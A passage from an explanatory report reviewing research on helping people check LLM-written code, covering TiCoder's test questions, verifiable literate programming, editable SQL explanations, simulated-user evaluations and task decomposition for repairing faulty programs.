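| "aa_bb_cc" gives true | pass | pass | fail | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb" gives true | pass | pass | pass | 0 |

The model's two mistaken tests help narrow down the programs, but the only correct test, "aa_bb", doesn't because every program passes it. If the user rejects "Hello_world", TiCoder removes program 1. The score of "aa_bb_cc" then rises to 1, and rejecting that test leaves only program 3. Asking about "aa_bb_cc" first would have removed both wrong programs with one question, but TiCoder can't score it higher for that reason because it computes scores before the user answers.

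Before the user answers, TiCoder would rank program 1 first and program 3, the correct one, last, since program 1 passes all three tests and program 3 passes only one. The model made the same mistakes in its tests as in its programs, and only the user's answers reveal this.

TiCoder can only pick from the tests it already has, whereas APEL searches for a distinguishing input. If none of TiCoder's tests contained two students with the same first name, it could not expose the name-matching query. A test that splits the programs evenly may also fail to produce a useful question. In one exercise, the highest-scoring test asserted that a function should return 0 for an empty list. Of 80 programs, 8 passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, which gives a score of 0.73. But the correct program also crashed on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and the question did not help.

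### The study with programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues recruited 15 people who could program in Python, 11 of them with more than five years' experience. Lahiri later described them as professional developers, but nine worked in academia. The three tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises for beginners. One was the underscore function. Another was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. The last was to find the largest product of neighbouring numbers that form an increasing run.

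Each task had one correct program and four faulty attempts by GPT-3.5. Participants could run the code and had up to 15 minutes to pick the correct program or decide that there was none. Each participant was meant to do one task without tests, one with two tests to approve or reject, and one with two test inputs to supply outputs for. A judgment counted as correct only if the participant had also answered the tests correctly.

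| Average | No tests | Approve or reject | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct judgments | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Self-reported workload (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |
| Confidence (0 to 20) | 13.5 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Approving or rejecting tests led to significantly more correct judgments than working without tests (p = 0.001), while supplying outputs did not. Both versions significantly reduced the workload. The differences in time were not significant, but answering the tests did not seem to slow people down. Participants who supplied outputs were as confident as those who only approved or rejected tests, although they were wrong more often.

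That last difference may be due to chance. The published averages are consistent with 6 correct judgments out of 15 without tests, 11 out of 13 with approval, and 11 out of 17 with supplied outputs. If approving tests and supplying outputs worked equally well, a gap at least this large would appear about 40% of the time.

The recordings suggest why the tests helped. Three people who weren't shown tests failed the underscore task, each choosing a different wrong program. One ran nothing, and the other two wrote their own tests but none that exposed the fault, much like Hocquette and colleagues' participants. On the product task, people without tests struggled to ask the interviewer what an increasing run was until they had made up an example, while people with tests could point to one of those.

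However, participants who answered both tests correctly still had three or four of the five programs left to choose from. Someone unable to read code would have had to guess, with a 25% to 33% chance of success, compared with 20% when guessing among all five. The programmers did much better because they could inspect and run the remaining programs. The rise from 0.40 to 0.84 therefore shows how much tests help people who can already judge code, and a non-expert with the same two tests would have gained far less.

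### Approving an output or supplying it

In the missing-number task, one test used the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the output 0. This is correct because the count starts from 0, which the list does not contain. Everyone who saw this output approved it. But when participants had to supply the output, half (probably only three people) wrote 0 and the other half wrote 3, the first gap inside the list.

Seeing the 0 may have reminded participants of the words "starting from 0". They may also have trusted the model and approved its output without working out the answer themselves. The study can't separate these explanations because the output was right, so participants would have approved it in either case.

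The underscore task provides some evidence that people didn't blindly trust the model's tests. Both tests for this task had wrong outputs, such as true for "Hello_world", and everyone who saw them rejected them. But a capital H is easy to notice in text that should be all lowercase. Four of the five people who had to supply the output for that input got it right.

Showing people the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the wrong output 3 would have tested deference better. Anyone who would have written 3 unprompted would presumably have approved it, and some others might have too. Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that participants might not have caught such a mistake. The approvers' perfect record on these two tasks was therefore partly due to luck, since the model proposed the right output where people tend to make mistakes and gave plainly wrong outputs only where people rarely do. Showing 0 and 3 side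 by side, as APEL would, might remind people of the forgotten words without suggesting that either answer is right.

The participants were also interpreting someone else's request. A person who had written "starting from 0" themselves would be less likely to forget it, so real users might make fewer mistakes of this kind.

### The simulation, and the cost of a wrong answer

Fakhoury and colleagues also tested TiCoder on 427 exercises from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, a similar collection, using a simulated user that had the correct solutions. For each exercise, a model wrote 100 programs and 50 tests. The researchers measured pass@1, which here is the share of exercises on which the program at the top of the list passes all the hidden checks.

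The paper's abstract reports that pass@1 rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five answers. The paper's detailed results don't bear this out. Across all seven models and both collections, they average out at about 34 points when the simulated user supplies outputs and 26 when it only approves or rejects. For the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, the gain with supplied outputs was 16 to 22 points. These are some of the results for MBPP, in percent:

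| | CodeGen-6B | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without questions | 15 | 62 | 70 |
| One approval or rejection | 29 | 75 | 81 |
| Five approvals or rejections | 54 | 79 | 83 |
| Five supplied outputs | 67 | 82 | 86 |
| Correct program among the 100 | 70 | 85 | 87 |

For the GPT models, the first answer brought most of the gain. As with APEL, the model's candidates limited how much the answers could help, and with five supplied outputs the results came close to that limit.

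Supplying the correct output rules out more programs than rejecting a wrong one. If a test gives 3 as the output for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 and the user answers "fail", programs that return 1 or 5 remain. If the user instead supplies the correct output, 0, those programs are removed too. But for the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, this advantage was about three points at most after five answers. It would disappear if people made even slightly more mistakes when supplying outputs, so approving or rejecting tests looks like the better choice for these models.

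The researchers also tried putting tests into GPT-4's instructions instead of using them to remove programs. On MBPP, pass@1 was 78% with one test in the instructions and 81% with all the available tests, which were the same tests the program then had to pass. TiCoder reached 82% after one approval or rejection. The comparison favours TiCoder, which could choose among 100 programs. But it also shows that a model can be given tests and still write a program that fails them, so running the tests is safer than trusting the model to follow them.

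All the simulated results assume a user who always answers correctly. A real user might not know the 100th prime number offhand or might overlook a word, so Fakhoury and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on what real users could achieve.

With real users, a single mistake is enough to eliminate every correct program. All correct programs return the same output on any input the request covers, so a wrong answer contradicts all of them. If someone wrongly says that the list 1, 2, 4, 6 should give 3, TiCoder removes them all, and no later answer can bring them back.

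Suppose a user judges each test correctly 90% of the time. One question would raise GPT-4-turbo's pass@1 on MBPP only from 70% to about 73%. Five questions would lower it to about 49%, because the chance of five correct answers in a row is 59%. Even one question would help only if the user were right more than 86% of the time. For CodeGen-6B, which starts at 15%, 52% would be enough. This calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every exercise, which is surely too simple. Still, the better the model, the more reliable its reviewer has to be for the questions to help.

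Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a test when unsure. APEL avoids the problem by lowering a candidate's probability instead of removing it.

### How well people judge generated tests

The study with programmers also favoured TiCoder in other ways. The functions were short, and the researchers had selected tests that each caught one or two of the faulty programs. Without that selection, a model's tests might not catch any faulty programs. Tests also don't suit every program. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* that the results of data analysis are often statistical and hard to judge from example inputs and outputs.

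Research on older tools that generate tests without a language model suggests that people may often misjudge generated tests. Honfi and Micskei (2017), in *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, asked 54 graduate students to judge 15 tests each. A tool had generated the tests by running code from two real projects and recording the code's outputs. The researchers had put three faults into each project, so some of the recorded outputs were wrong. The students could read the documentation, run the tests and step through the code. Even so, the median student approved 33% of the wrong tests and rejected 25% of the correct ones. Only two students judged all 15 correctly.

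Some of the errors arose because the documentation left out a special case. One function correctly returned infinity for numbers too large for it to handle, but many students rejected the test, probably because they expected an error message. A TiCoder user who made the same mistake would remove every correct program.

Pastore, Mariani and Fraser (2013) came closest to testing this approach with non-programmers. In *CrowdOracles*, they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to check generated tests. The workers saw each test as Java code, with links to the documentation. They could accept the stated output, correct it, ask for its removal, or say that the documentation was insufficient.

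Unscreened workers chose the wrong option 62% of the time and recognized only 20% of the wrong outputs. Pastore and colleagues then admitted only workers who passed a short test of their ability to judge such code. These workers were right 90% of the time about a simple, well-documented piece of software and 69% of the time about harder cases. Groups did better on the simple software: when at least three of five workers had to agree, they reached the right decision 93% of the time and the wrong one 4% of the time. On the harder cases, the group was still wrong about a third of the time, because many workers drew the same wrong conclusion from unclear documentation.

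This doesn't show that non-programmers can't judge tests. Nobody knows how many of the unscreened workers could program, and some may have clicked through quickly for the money. The tests were also in Java. Almost anyone can answer "A new, empty list was created; should the program report that it is empty?", but fewer people can judge a line of code that compares a method's result with the word "false". TiCoder's simpler tests would be easy to reword as plain questions like this one. Even without code to read, though, the students who used APEL chose the correct output only 72% of the time. Their task was harder than many of TiCoder's questions, but 72% is well below the 86% that GPT-4-turbo's reviewer would need.

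### From tests to full specifications

Even a user who answers every question correctly has only fixed the program's behaviour on a few inputs. Lahiri treats approved tests as the simplest form of what he calls intent formalization, the automatic translation of a person's informal intentions into statements that a computer can check. More demanding forms cover more inputs:

| Form | What it contains | What it allows |
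|---|---|---|
| Test | One input and its output | Checking the program on that input |
| Code contract | Conditions that every output must meet | Checking each output whenever the program runs |
| Logical contract | Conditions in a language designed for proofs | Proving that the program is right for all inputs |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description in a specialized notation | Generating a correct program from the description |

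Lahiri's example of a request to remove duplicates shows the difference. If the user wants to drop every number that occurs more than once, a test can check that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 gives 1, 3, 4. Lahiri's code contract requires that, for any list, the result contains every number that occurs exactly once in the original list and no others. The most demanding form is already practical in some narrow areas. For example, the 3DGen system has produced programs for reading 20 standard network formats, with proof that they match their specifications.

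A proof only shows that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Lahiri emphasizes that only the user can determine whether it is right. His own contract would wrongly accept 1, 1, 3, 4 as the result for the list above, because each of these numbers occurs once in that list and the result includes every number that does. The single test rules this result out, but it covers only one list.

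Experts miss such gaps too. In another of Lahiri's examples, a specification for finding the elements two lists have in common required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, but an empty list always meets these conditions, so a program that always returns one would pass. An automated check exposed the problem by replacing the known correct output of a test with a wrong one and seeing whether the specification rejected it. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct output is 2, 3, but the specification also accepts an empty list.

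Approved tests can also help non-experts check a contract they may be unable to judge themselves. The tests can show that the contract is too strict if it rejects an approved output, or too loose if it accepts an altered version of one. This check depends on the quality of the tests and the alterations, and it can mislead if the user approved a wrong output.

Asking people to judge the contracts directly would probably be less reliable. *OASIs Oracle Assessment and Improvement Tool* cites a study of developers who judged automatically inferred invariants, which are conditions that should hold whenever a program runs. On average, the developers accepted between 26% and 59% of the incorrect ones. A non-expert would also need the conditions explained in plain language, which Lahiri lists as an unsolved problem.

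## Translating code into plain language for review: verifiable literate programming

A test covers one input, while an English description of a program can cover every input. Any chatbot will write such a description on request, but it may describe what similar programs usually do instead of what this one does.

In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They made a small change to a program, such as deleting a line, and had a model explain both versions in plain English. The model passed if a researcher could identify the change by comparing the two explanations. One function returned the first item of a collection that keeps its smallest item first. When they made it return the last item, GPT-4 still described it as returning the smallest. Another program printed the contents of customers'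 shopping carts after the label "Wallet:", and GPT-4 based its description on the label. Other explanations were accurate but too general to mention the changed detail.

On 150 altered versions of short programs written by people, GPT-4's explanations revealed 49.3% of the changes and GPT-5.2's revealed 85.3%. In nearly half of its successes, GPT-5.2's explanations also included a warning that something was wrong, which would help a reviewer. But these programs were easy to explain. On a separate set of larger programs, GPT-4's rate fell to 17.3% for the most complex ones, and the researchers did not test GPT-5.2 on that set. They also suspect that GPT-5.2 often succeeds by detecting departures from well-known algorithms, which would not help with a rule only the user knows.

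One way to check an explanation is to write tests from it and run them on the code. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (2024), a filter based on this idea could remove only 46% of the inaccurate comments while keeping 72% of the correct ones.

### Step-by-step explanations that users can edit

Another approach is to generate the explanation from the code by fixed rules, so that the two always match. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for SQL with a system called STEPS. STEPS splits a query into clauses, puts them in the order the database runs them, and translates each one. For example, SELECT becomes "Return" and ORDER BY becomes "Sort the records based on". If a step is wrong, the user rewrites it in English, and STEPS changes only that part of the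 query.

Tian, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *SQLucid*, added two features. Pointing at a column's name in the explanation highlights the column in the database, and clicking on a step shows the table as it stands after that step. In both studies, participants had ten minutes for eight requests from Spider, and used two older systems for comparison. One asks clarifying questions, and the other lets users change parts of the query through drop-down menus. The table shows the share of completed tasks that were correct, in percent:

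| Study | Clarifying questions | Drop-down menus | Editable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS, 24 participants | 57 | 68 | 86 |
| SQLucid, 30 participants | 56 | 67 | 85 |

Ten people in the STEPS study and 15 in the SQLucid study had never used SQL. With SQLucid, the beginners got an average of 5.4 tasks right and the experts got 5.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first query was right in only 48% of the tasks, so people found and repaired many errors. But everyone in the SQLucid study was a university student. They also rated their confidence in the final query at 6.42 out of 7 on average, although 15% of the queries they completed were wrong.

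Most of the accuracy seems to come from the editable steps. In a follow-up with eight people, accuracy was 81.6% with those steps alone, compared with 84.3% with highlighting and intermediate results as well. The extra features mainly helped people finish more tasks in the time available.

An explanation can describe a query accurately without revealing a mistake about the data. When SQLucid's first author used it for 100 requests, 5 failed because of misunderstandings. One query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database used "France". The query's explanation would have been accurate and sounded right despite this error.

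Missing steps are easy to overlook here too, as the paper's example shows. A user, Alice, wants the most popular destination in the first quarter of 2022 and the airport with the most flights to it. The system picks the destination using only January flights, from any year, and then looks for the airport. Alice corrects the dates in the first part and is satisfied. But the second part has no date condition, so it counts flights from every period in the database. If she wanted only flights from that quarter, the answer could be wrong.

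*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to spreadsheets. A model writes Python that the user never sees, and a program turns the Python into editable English steps. In the paper's example, a journalist wants the average length of each astronaut's missions. One astronaut spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, listed as "STS-119 (Discovery), ISS-31/32 (Soyuz)". The hidden Python code counts how often "STS" appears, finds one mission, and gives an average of 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5. Astronauts with no "STS" mission get an empty cell, which makes the journalist suspicious. She reads the English step, sees the faulty count, and tells the system to count the commas and add one.

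Liu and colleagues compared this system with one that asked users to break the task into steps themselves. All 24 participants completed all three tasks, and neither the time nor the number of attempts differed significantly between the two systems. But people using this system were better at recognizing a partly correct answer and building on it. For example, when the program counted Super Bowls held in New Orleans instead of those won by the city's team, one participant immediately noticed that it had used the "Host City" column. However, the tables had only about 25 rows, and just three participants had little or no programming experience.

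Editing was also less precise than in STEPS, because the model rewrote the whole program from the edited steps. Even when the researchers sent the steps back unchanged, the new program gave the same output only about 85% of the time.

### How verifiable literate programming works

Yuan and colleagues extended this approach to longer Python programs, which are tedious to read line by line, even when translated into English. Their method, verifiable literate programming (VLP), takes its name from Donald Knuth's idea of writing programs mainly for people to read. It directs the user to the lines most likely to be wrong and uses software for some of the remaining checks.

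Suppose a teacher types: "Work out what each child going on the trip should pay, in whole pounds, so that we can pay for the coach. Replies are yes, no or blank." A model might write this program:

```
def price_per_child(coach_cost, replies):
    assert "yes" in replies
    going = 0
    for reply in replies:
        if reply != "no":
            going = going + 1
    price = coach_cost // going
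    assert price * going >= coach_cost
    return price
```

The lines that begin with "assert" are properties, which are conditions that must hold when the program reaches them. VLP encourages the model to write them along with the code. Here the first requires that at least one child is going, and the second that the money collected covers the coach. The program then goes through four steps.

**Translation.** Fixed rules turn the Python into structured English, roughly like this:

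```
There is a price_per_child function, whose inputs are coach_cost and replies
At this point, assume that replies contains "yes"
going = 0
For each reply in replies, if reply is not "no", going = going + 1
price = coach_cost / going, rounded down
At this point, price * going is at least coach_cost
Return price
```

The rules follow a formal grammar that allows only one reading of each sentence. They keep the formulas because most people can read simple arithmetic.

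**Linking.** A model divides the request into parts the program must carry out, such as "each child going on the trip" and "so that we can pay for the coach". For each part, VLP finds the three most similar pieces of the English text, and a model decides which of them correspond to it. The first part corresponds to the line that counts replies, and the second to the condition about the coach.

**Questions.** A model then compares the linked parts and looks for parts of either text that have no counterpart. These are the main kinds of mismatch, with examples for the school trip:

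| Mismatch | Example | What VLP asks |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the request has no matching line | No line rounds to whole pounds | Should the program do this? |
| A line has no basis in the request | The program leaves out children who owe money | Is this intended? |
| The request leaves a choice open | A blank reply could mean yes or no | Which did you mean? |
| A linked line does something different | The program divides by the number of adults | Which operation or value is right? |
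| The order or conditions differ | The program sets the price before counting | When should this happen? |

In this program, the line "if reply is not 'no'" counts blank replies as children who are going. VLP highlights the line and shows a question about it. The teacher can accept the suggested change, keep the text or write a comment. If only "yes" should count, a model corrects the Python, and VLP translates it again. With a £300 coach, 15 yeses and 5 blanks, the price per child rises from £15 to £20. At the old price, the 15 children would have paid only £225.

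**Checking the properties.** Once the user has approved the text, a bounded model checker called CrossHair searches for inputs that break the properties. It treats the inputs as unknowns instead of trying particular numbers, follows the possible paths through the program up to some limit, and works out whether a property can fail on any of them. If two children are going, the program charges each one half the cost, rounded down, so the total falls short whenever the cost is odd. The checker might report a cost of £101, for which each child pays £50, leaving £1 unpaid. A model then changes the program to round up.

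Only the teacher's answer could have fixed the treatment of blank replies. The faulty program charged 20 children £15 each, which satisfies the property because the property uses the same wrong count. Like Lahiri's contracts, the property may also be too loose, since a program that charged every child £1,000 more than necessary would pass. As with the SQL tools, the search could also miss a fault beyond its limit, such as one that appears only with a longer list of replies.

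### Which errors the English text reveals

Before building the system, Yuan and colleagues studied the errors that users would have to find. They had two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, write programs for the 148 tasks in BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of Python tasks that have detailed instructions and rely heavily on libraries (collections of ready-made code). They translated each program into structured English, and two experienced programmers judged whether each bug was visible in the translation.

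| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 191 | 203 |
| Visible in the English text | 156 (82%) | 169 (83%) |

Between 86% and 90% of the visible bugs could be recognized from the faulty line and a few lines around it. Underspecified requests caused 44% to 47% of the visible bugs. For instance, a model might leave out records that the user wanted to keep, or return a default value where the user expected an error message.

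These percentages show what a reader could find in principle. The two programmers also had the code, the tests and the error message, so they knew what had gone wrong before deciding whether the text showed it. A teacher who sees only the text might read "if reply is not 'no'" without thinking of blank replies.

The bugs that stay hidden in the English version mostly involve library functions, whose names don't fully describe what they do. For example, Python's command for sorting a list rearranges the list itself and returns nothing, so `ranked = scores.sort()` leaves the variable "ranked" empty. The English version might read "Sort scores then return to ranked", which looks sensible. After the user has approved the text, VLP has a model check for such mistakes, but this check depends on the model's knowledge and can't prove that there are none.

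The translation is also least reliable for library calls. Fixed rules can't turn every function name into readable English, so a model writes a short phrase for the call, such as "compute a distance matrix". The rules still determine the inputs, where the result goes, and the order of the steps, and the model can consult the function's official description. But the phrase could be wrong or too general, as in the experiments by Khatib and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues did not measure how faithful their translations are, reasoning that fixed rules produce most of the text. This reasoning is weaker for programs that consist largely of library calls.

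Users can also miss a bug that is visible in the text, because VLP folds the text into blocks and opens only those with a highlighted line. If the model that checks for mismatches misses one, the user will probably never see that line. The model is especially likely to miss a mismatch if it also wrote the program and misread the request. The links reduce this risk. Without them, GPT-5.4's pass@1 on the 148 hard tasks fell from 91.9% to 72.3%.

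### Results with a simulated user

Yuan and colleagues ran the full evaluation on 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench and on QuantCodeEval, in which models turn 30 finance papers into working code. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the programs. Another model played the user. It had the benchmark's correct solution, but could only answer questions and fix highlighted lines.

Depending on the model and the tasks, pass@1 ranged from 28.7% to 73.2% without any feedback and from 65.4% to 93.5% with VLP. The researchers also compared VLP with three other methods. In ClarifyGPT, the user answers questions about ambiguities in the request before the model writes the code. In TiCoder, described above, the user answers questions about tests. In PInG, from *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding* (Di and Zhang, 2025), a model writes an English comment for every statement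 and the user can edit the wrong ones. On BigCodeBench, VLP had the highest pass@1 with both models.

VLP's better results make sense given the other methods' limits. ClarifyGPT can't catch mistakes the model makes later, while writing the code. TiCoder's tests cover only a few inputs, and PInG's comments can describe what the code should do instead of what it does. But VLP might also do better partly because it generally asked more questions than ClarifyGPT, and each answer from the simulated user passes on some information from the correct solution. Limiting every method to the same number of questions would have shown how much each answer helped.

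The number of questions also matters to a real person:

| Questions per task | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 8.8 | 2.9 |
| QuantCodeEval | 86.1 | 11.6 |

Answering 86 questions at half a minute each would take 43 minutes. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, so at least a third only confirmed what the program already did. PInG requires more reading, because it shows a comment for every statement.

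Some of the remaining failures might not matter to real users. One task asked for a program that deletes certain files and logs their names, but the benchmark's check also required a particular Python logging function, which the request never mentioned. A user who found the right names in the log would probably be content. Failures in finance matter more. A test of an investment strategy must not use information that wasn't available on the day of the trade. If the model doesn't recognize this mistake, it won't ask the user about it. Even if it asks and the user gives the right answer, it may fail to repair the code.

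### Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

STEPS was much more accurate with a simulated user than with real people. When the simulated user spotted every error and described the correction perfectly, 97.9% of the queries were correct. With real people, 86% of the completed queries were correct, or 71% of all the queries they were asked for. The two tests differed in their tasks, scoring and time limits, but Tian and colleagues also say that the simulation does not represent real use.

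A language model that plays the user may not make the same mistakes as a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on tasks in which an AI agent assists a customer. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated shoppers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the shopper changed the agents' success rates by up to nine percentage points.

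None of these tasks involved reviewing code. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) raises a more relevant worry for code review, pointing out that a simulated user may sound natural while approving something broken. A simulated user that has the correct solution may also have the opposite problem, readily answering a question that a real person has never considered.

Yuan and colleagues compared their simulated user's answers with those of the people in their study. Three judges, who did not know where an answer came from, scored its correctness from 0 to 2. The researchers then calculated agreement as

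```
agreement = 1 − average of |s − h| / 2
```

where *s* is the simulated user's score on a question and *h* is the average score of the people who answered it. A value of 1 means that their answers were equally good.

| Agreement on correctness | Simulated user and people | Among people |
|---|---|---|
| VLP | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ClarifyGPT | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| PInG | 0.64 | 0.87 |

For VLP, the simulated user differed from people about as much as people differed from each other, which Yuan and colleagues take as support for the simulation. But the measure ignores the direction of the difference. If the simulated user scored 2 every time and people always averaged 1.38, the agreement would also be 0.69, even though the simulation would overstate how well people do. Each group's average score would have shown whether this happened. The researchers left TiCoder out of this comparison because its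 users only accept or reject tests, so there is no direct evidence of whether people would answer its questions as well as the simulated user did.

### The study with eight people

The study with real users had eight participants, four professional programmers and four people with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks for which GPT-5.4's first program had been wrong, six from BigCodeBench and two from QuantCodeEval. Each participant used each of the four methods on two tasks, so there were 16 attempts per method. For every task, one programmer and one less experienced person used each method.

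With VLP, the final pass rate fell between the simulated user's rates with DeepSeek and with GPT-5.4. Participants rated VLP highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident about using it. They also found VLP less laborious than PInG and TiCoder. VLP slowed people down on short tasks. On the finance tasks and some of the longer BigCodeBench tasks, methods faster than VLP produced fewer correct programs, and methods about as accurate took longer.

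Sixteen attempts are too few to rank the methods with confidence. A method that works three quarters of the time could easily succeed in 9 to 15 of them, and these attempts came from only eight people. People with little programming experience made just eight of the attempts with VLP, too few to estimate how much less they gain from it than programmers do.

The choice of tasks also favoured methods that ask many questions. Every first program was wrong, so users were right to be suspicious, and nobody could spoil a correct program by changing it. In ordinary use, many programs are right the first time. A reviewer who is asked nine questions about such a program might mistakenly change a correct line, and the study does not measure how often that would happen.

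## Splitting a program into parts that can be checked separately

Even an accurate translation of a tangled program is tangled, so the reader has to follow all of it to judge one line. Programmers deal with this by dividing a program into functions, small named pieces that each do one job and pass on the result. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a language model divide faulty programs into functions and state the purpose of each, so that people could find the faulty one and repair it. People may need this help more in future because models trained on weak checks write less modular code, as a later section describes.

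### One wrong part

Suppose a teacher wants to know how many 50-seat coaches to book for a school trip. A model might write two functions:

```
def count_going(replies):
    # Counts the children whose reply is "yes"
    return replies.count("yes")

def coaches_needed(children):
    # Finds the smallest number of 50-seat coaches
    # that can carry this many children
    return children // 50 + 1
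```

The program gives the result of `count_going` to `coaches_needed`. The symbol // divides and rounds down, so for 120 children the program calculates 2 + 1 = 3 coaches, which is correct. It is wrong only when the children would exactly fill the coaches. For 100 children, it books three coaches instead of two.

To expose this by testing the whole program, the teacher would need a list with exactly 50 or 100 yeses. Testing the parts is easier. Given the replies yes, no and yes, `count_going` should return 2, and it does. Given 49, 50 and 51 children, `coaches_needed` should return 1, 1 and 2, but it returns 1, 2 and 2, so the fault must be in that function. A programmer or a model can replace its last line with `return (children + 49) // 50` without changing `count_going`. The teacher can run these tests without reading any code, but still has to think of trying 50.

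### Correct parts, wrong program

Suppose three classes are going, and the model splits the job differently. One function finds how many coaches a class needs, and another adds up the coaches for all the classes. A class of 20 needs one coach, so three classes of 20 get three coaches, even though all 60 children would fit into two.

Both functions match their descriptions, so testing each against its description can't reveal the mistake. The model made the mistake when it split the program into parts, because it assumed that classes can't share a coach. The program would often look right, since three classes of 50 need three coaches either way. The request is also ambiguous, because the program is correct if the school wants to keep its classes on separate coaches.

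The teacher's best chance of catching the error is to compare the outline with the request before testing anything. "Find the coaches for each class, then add them up" is short, and someone who expected the classes to mix might object to it. Wen and colleagues describe a similar case, a program for a puzzle about doors that affect one another. Once the model had split the program into a function for all the doors and a function for a single door, people could see that it treated each door independently, which led them to the mistake.

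### Measuring whether a split helps

There are many ways to split a program, and simple rules don't work well. One such rule is to put every loop and every condition into its own function. When tested, this produced the most functions, and the simplest ones by a standard measure of code complexity, but it did not help people much.

The researchers therefore measured how quickly people could repair each version. They define the assistive value of a split program *A_d* as

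```
η(A_d) = ∫ eval(A_d at time t) dt,   from t = 0 to t = T
```

where eval is the share of tests the program passes after a person has worked on it for time *t*. The integral is the area under a graph of that share over time, so it rewards both a complete repair and a fast one. Suppose people have 60 minutes and the program passes 40% of the tests at first. If one split leads to a full repair after 12 minutes, its value is 0.4 × 12 + 1 × 48 = 52.8. A split that leads to the same repair after 40 minutes scores 36, and one that never leads to a repair scores 24.

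Assistive value gives little weight to errors that appear only on rare data. A program that passes 98% of its tests scores 58.8 if nobody repairs it and 60 if someone repairs it at once. A model that learns to raise assistive value would therefore gain almost nothing by exposing a fault like the one in the name-matching query, unless the tests included many schools that share a name.

Measuring assistive value takes a lot of work because someone has to do the repairs, but asking people which split looks more helpful is unreliable. The majority opinion of three programmers who had not tried the repairs was right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 66.7% of the time without examples of real repairs and 78.1% with them.

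### Teaching a model to split programs

To collect those examples, Wen and colleagues had three language models produce five split versions of each program. People repaired them and wrote down how the split had helped or hindered. The researchers then looked for pairs of versions with very different assistive values, where the comments explained the difference. They needed only five pairs, which they put into GPT-4's instructions instead of retraining it. For a new program, GPT-4 first makes an ordinary split and then works in three stages:

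1. It criticizes the split, predicting what would hinder a person.
2. It rewrites the split to address the criticism, producing several candidates.
3. It compares the candidates and picks the one it expects to help most.

One of the pairs is about a game with numbered chests of coins. In each move, a player picks a number *x* and takes a coin from chests *x*, 2*x* and 2*x* + 1, skipping any that are empty. The program should return the fewest moves that empty every chest, or −1 if this is impossible. With three chests, each move takes a coin from each, so chests with 1, 2 and 3 coins need three moves, but the model's program returns 1.

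The less helpful split had separate functions for preparing the list of chests and for making a move, and it buried one of the special cases inside the main calculation. The better split had one function to check whether the game can be finished and another to calculate the number of moves. People could quickly confirm that the first was right, leaving only the second to check. GPT-4 then applied the same idea to a new problem about piles. It gave two special cases their own functions, and people soon noticed that a third was missing. This is encouraging because people reading explanations tend to overlook missing steps.

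Splitting the program could also change what it does. The researchers rejected any version whose outputs differed from the original's on the test cases and had the model try again up to eight times.

### The study with programmers

The 30 participants, mostly college students, could all program in Python and spent 177 hours repairing programs. The 11 experts could solve the hard problems on LeetCode, a website of graded programming exercises, and six of them had won medals at national or international programming olympiads. The 19 "non-experts" could solve LeetCode's medium problems but rarely the hard ones. They could read and rewrite code, so they don't count as non-experts in this report. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these participants were more skilled than novices and leave non-programmers to future work.

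The test used 30 competition problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of fully repaired programs:

| | Original program | Program split by the method |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 9 of 30 (30%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Experts | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

Both improvements are statistically significant. Non-experts also brought the programs to an average of 68% of tests passed in 12 minutes instead of 40, and experts became 2.4 times as fast. The gains were very small on problems that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes and large on those that took them more than 40.

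The researchers conclude that the method lets non-experts match unassisted experts. Non-experts using the method solved two more problems than unassisted experts, but with only 30 problems, a real difference of 15 percentage points in either direction could easily go undetected. The method also did not narrow the experts' lead when both groups used it, which was 27 percentage points with both the original programs and the split ones.

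Unlike most reviewers, participants could also submit a repair at any time and see how many hidden tests it passed, so they knew whether they had finished. Every program was wrong to begin with, so nobody had to decide whether to trust one. The researchers did not test programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook, which they list as a limitation. The study therefore shows that splitting helps programmers repair code they know is broken, but it provides much less evidence that splitting would help someone notice a fault in code that looks fine.

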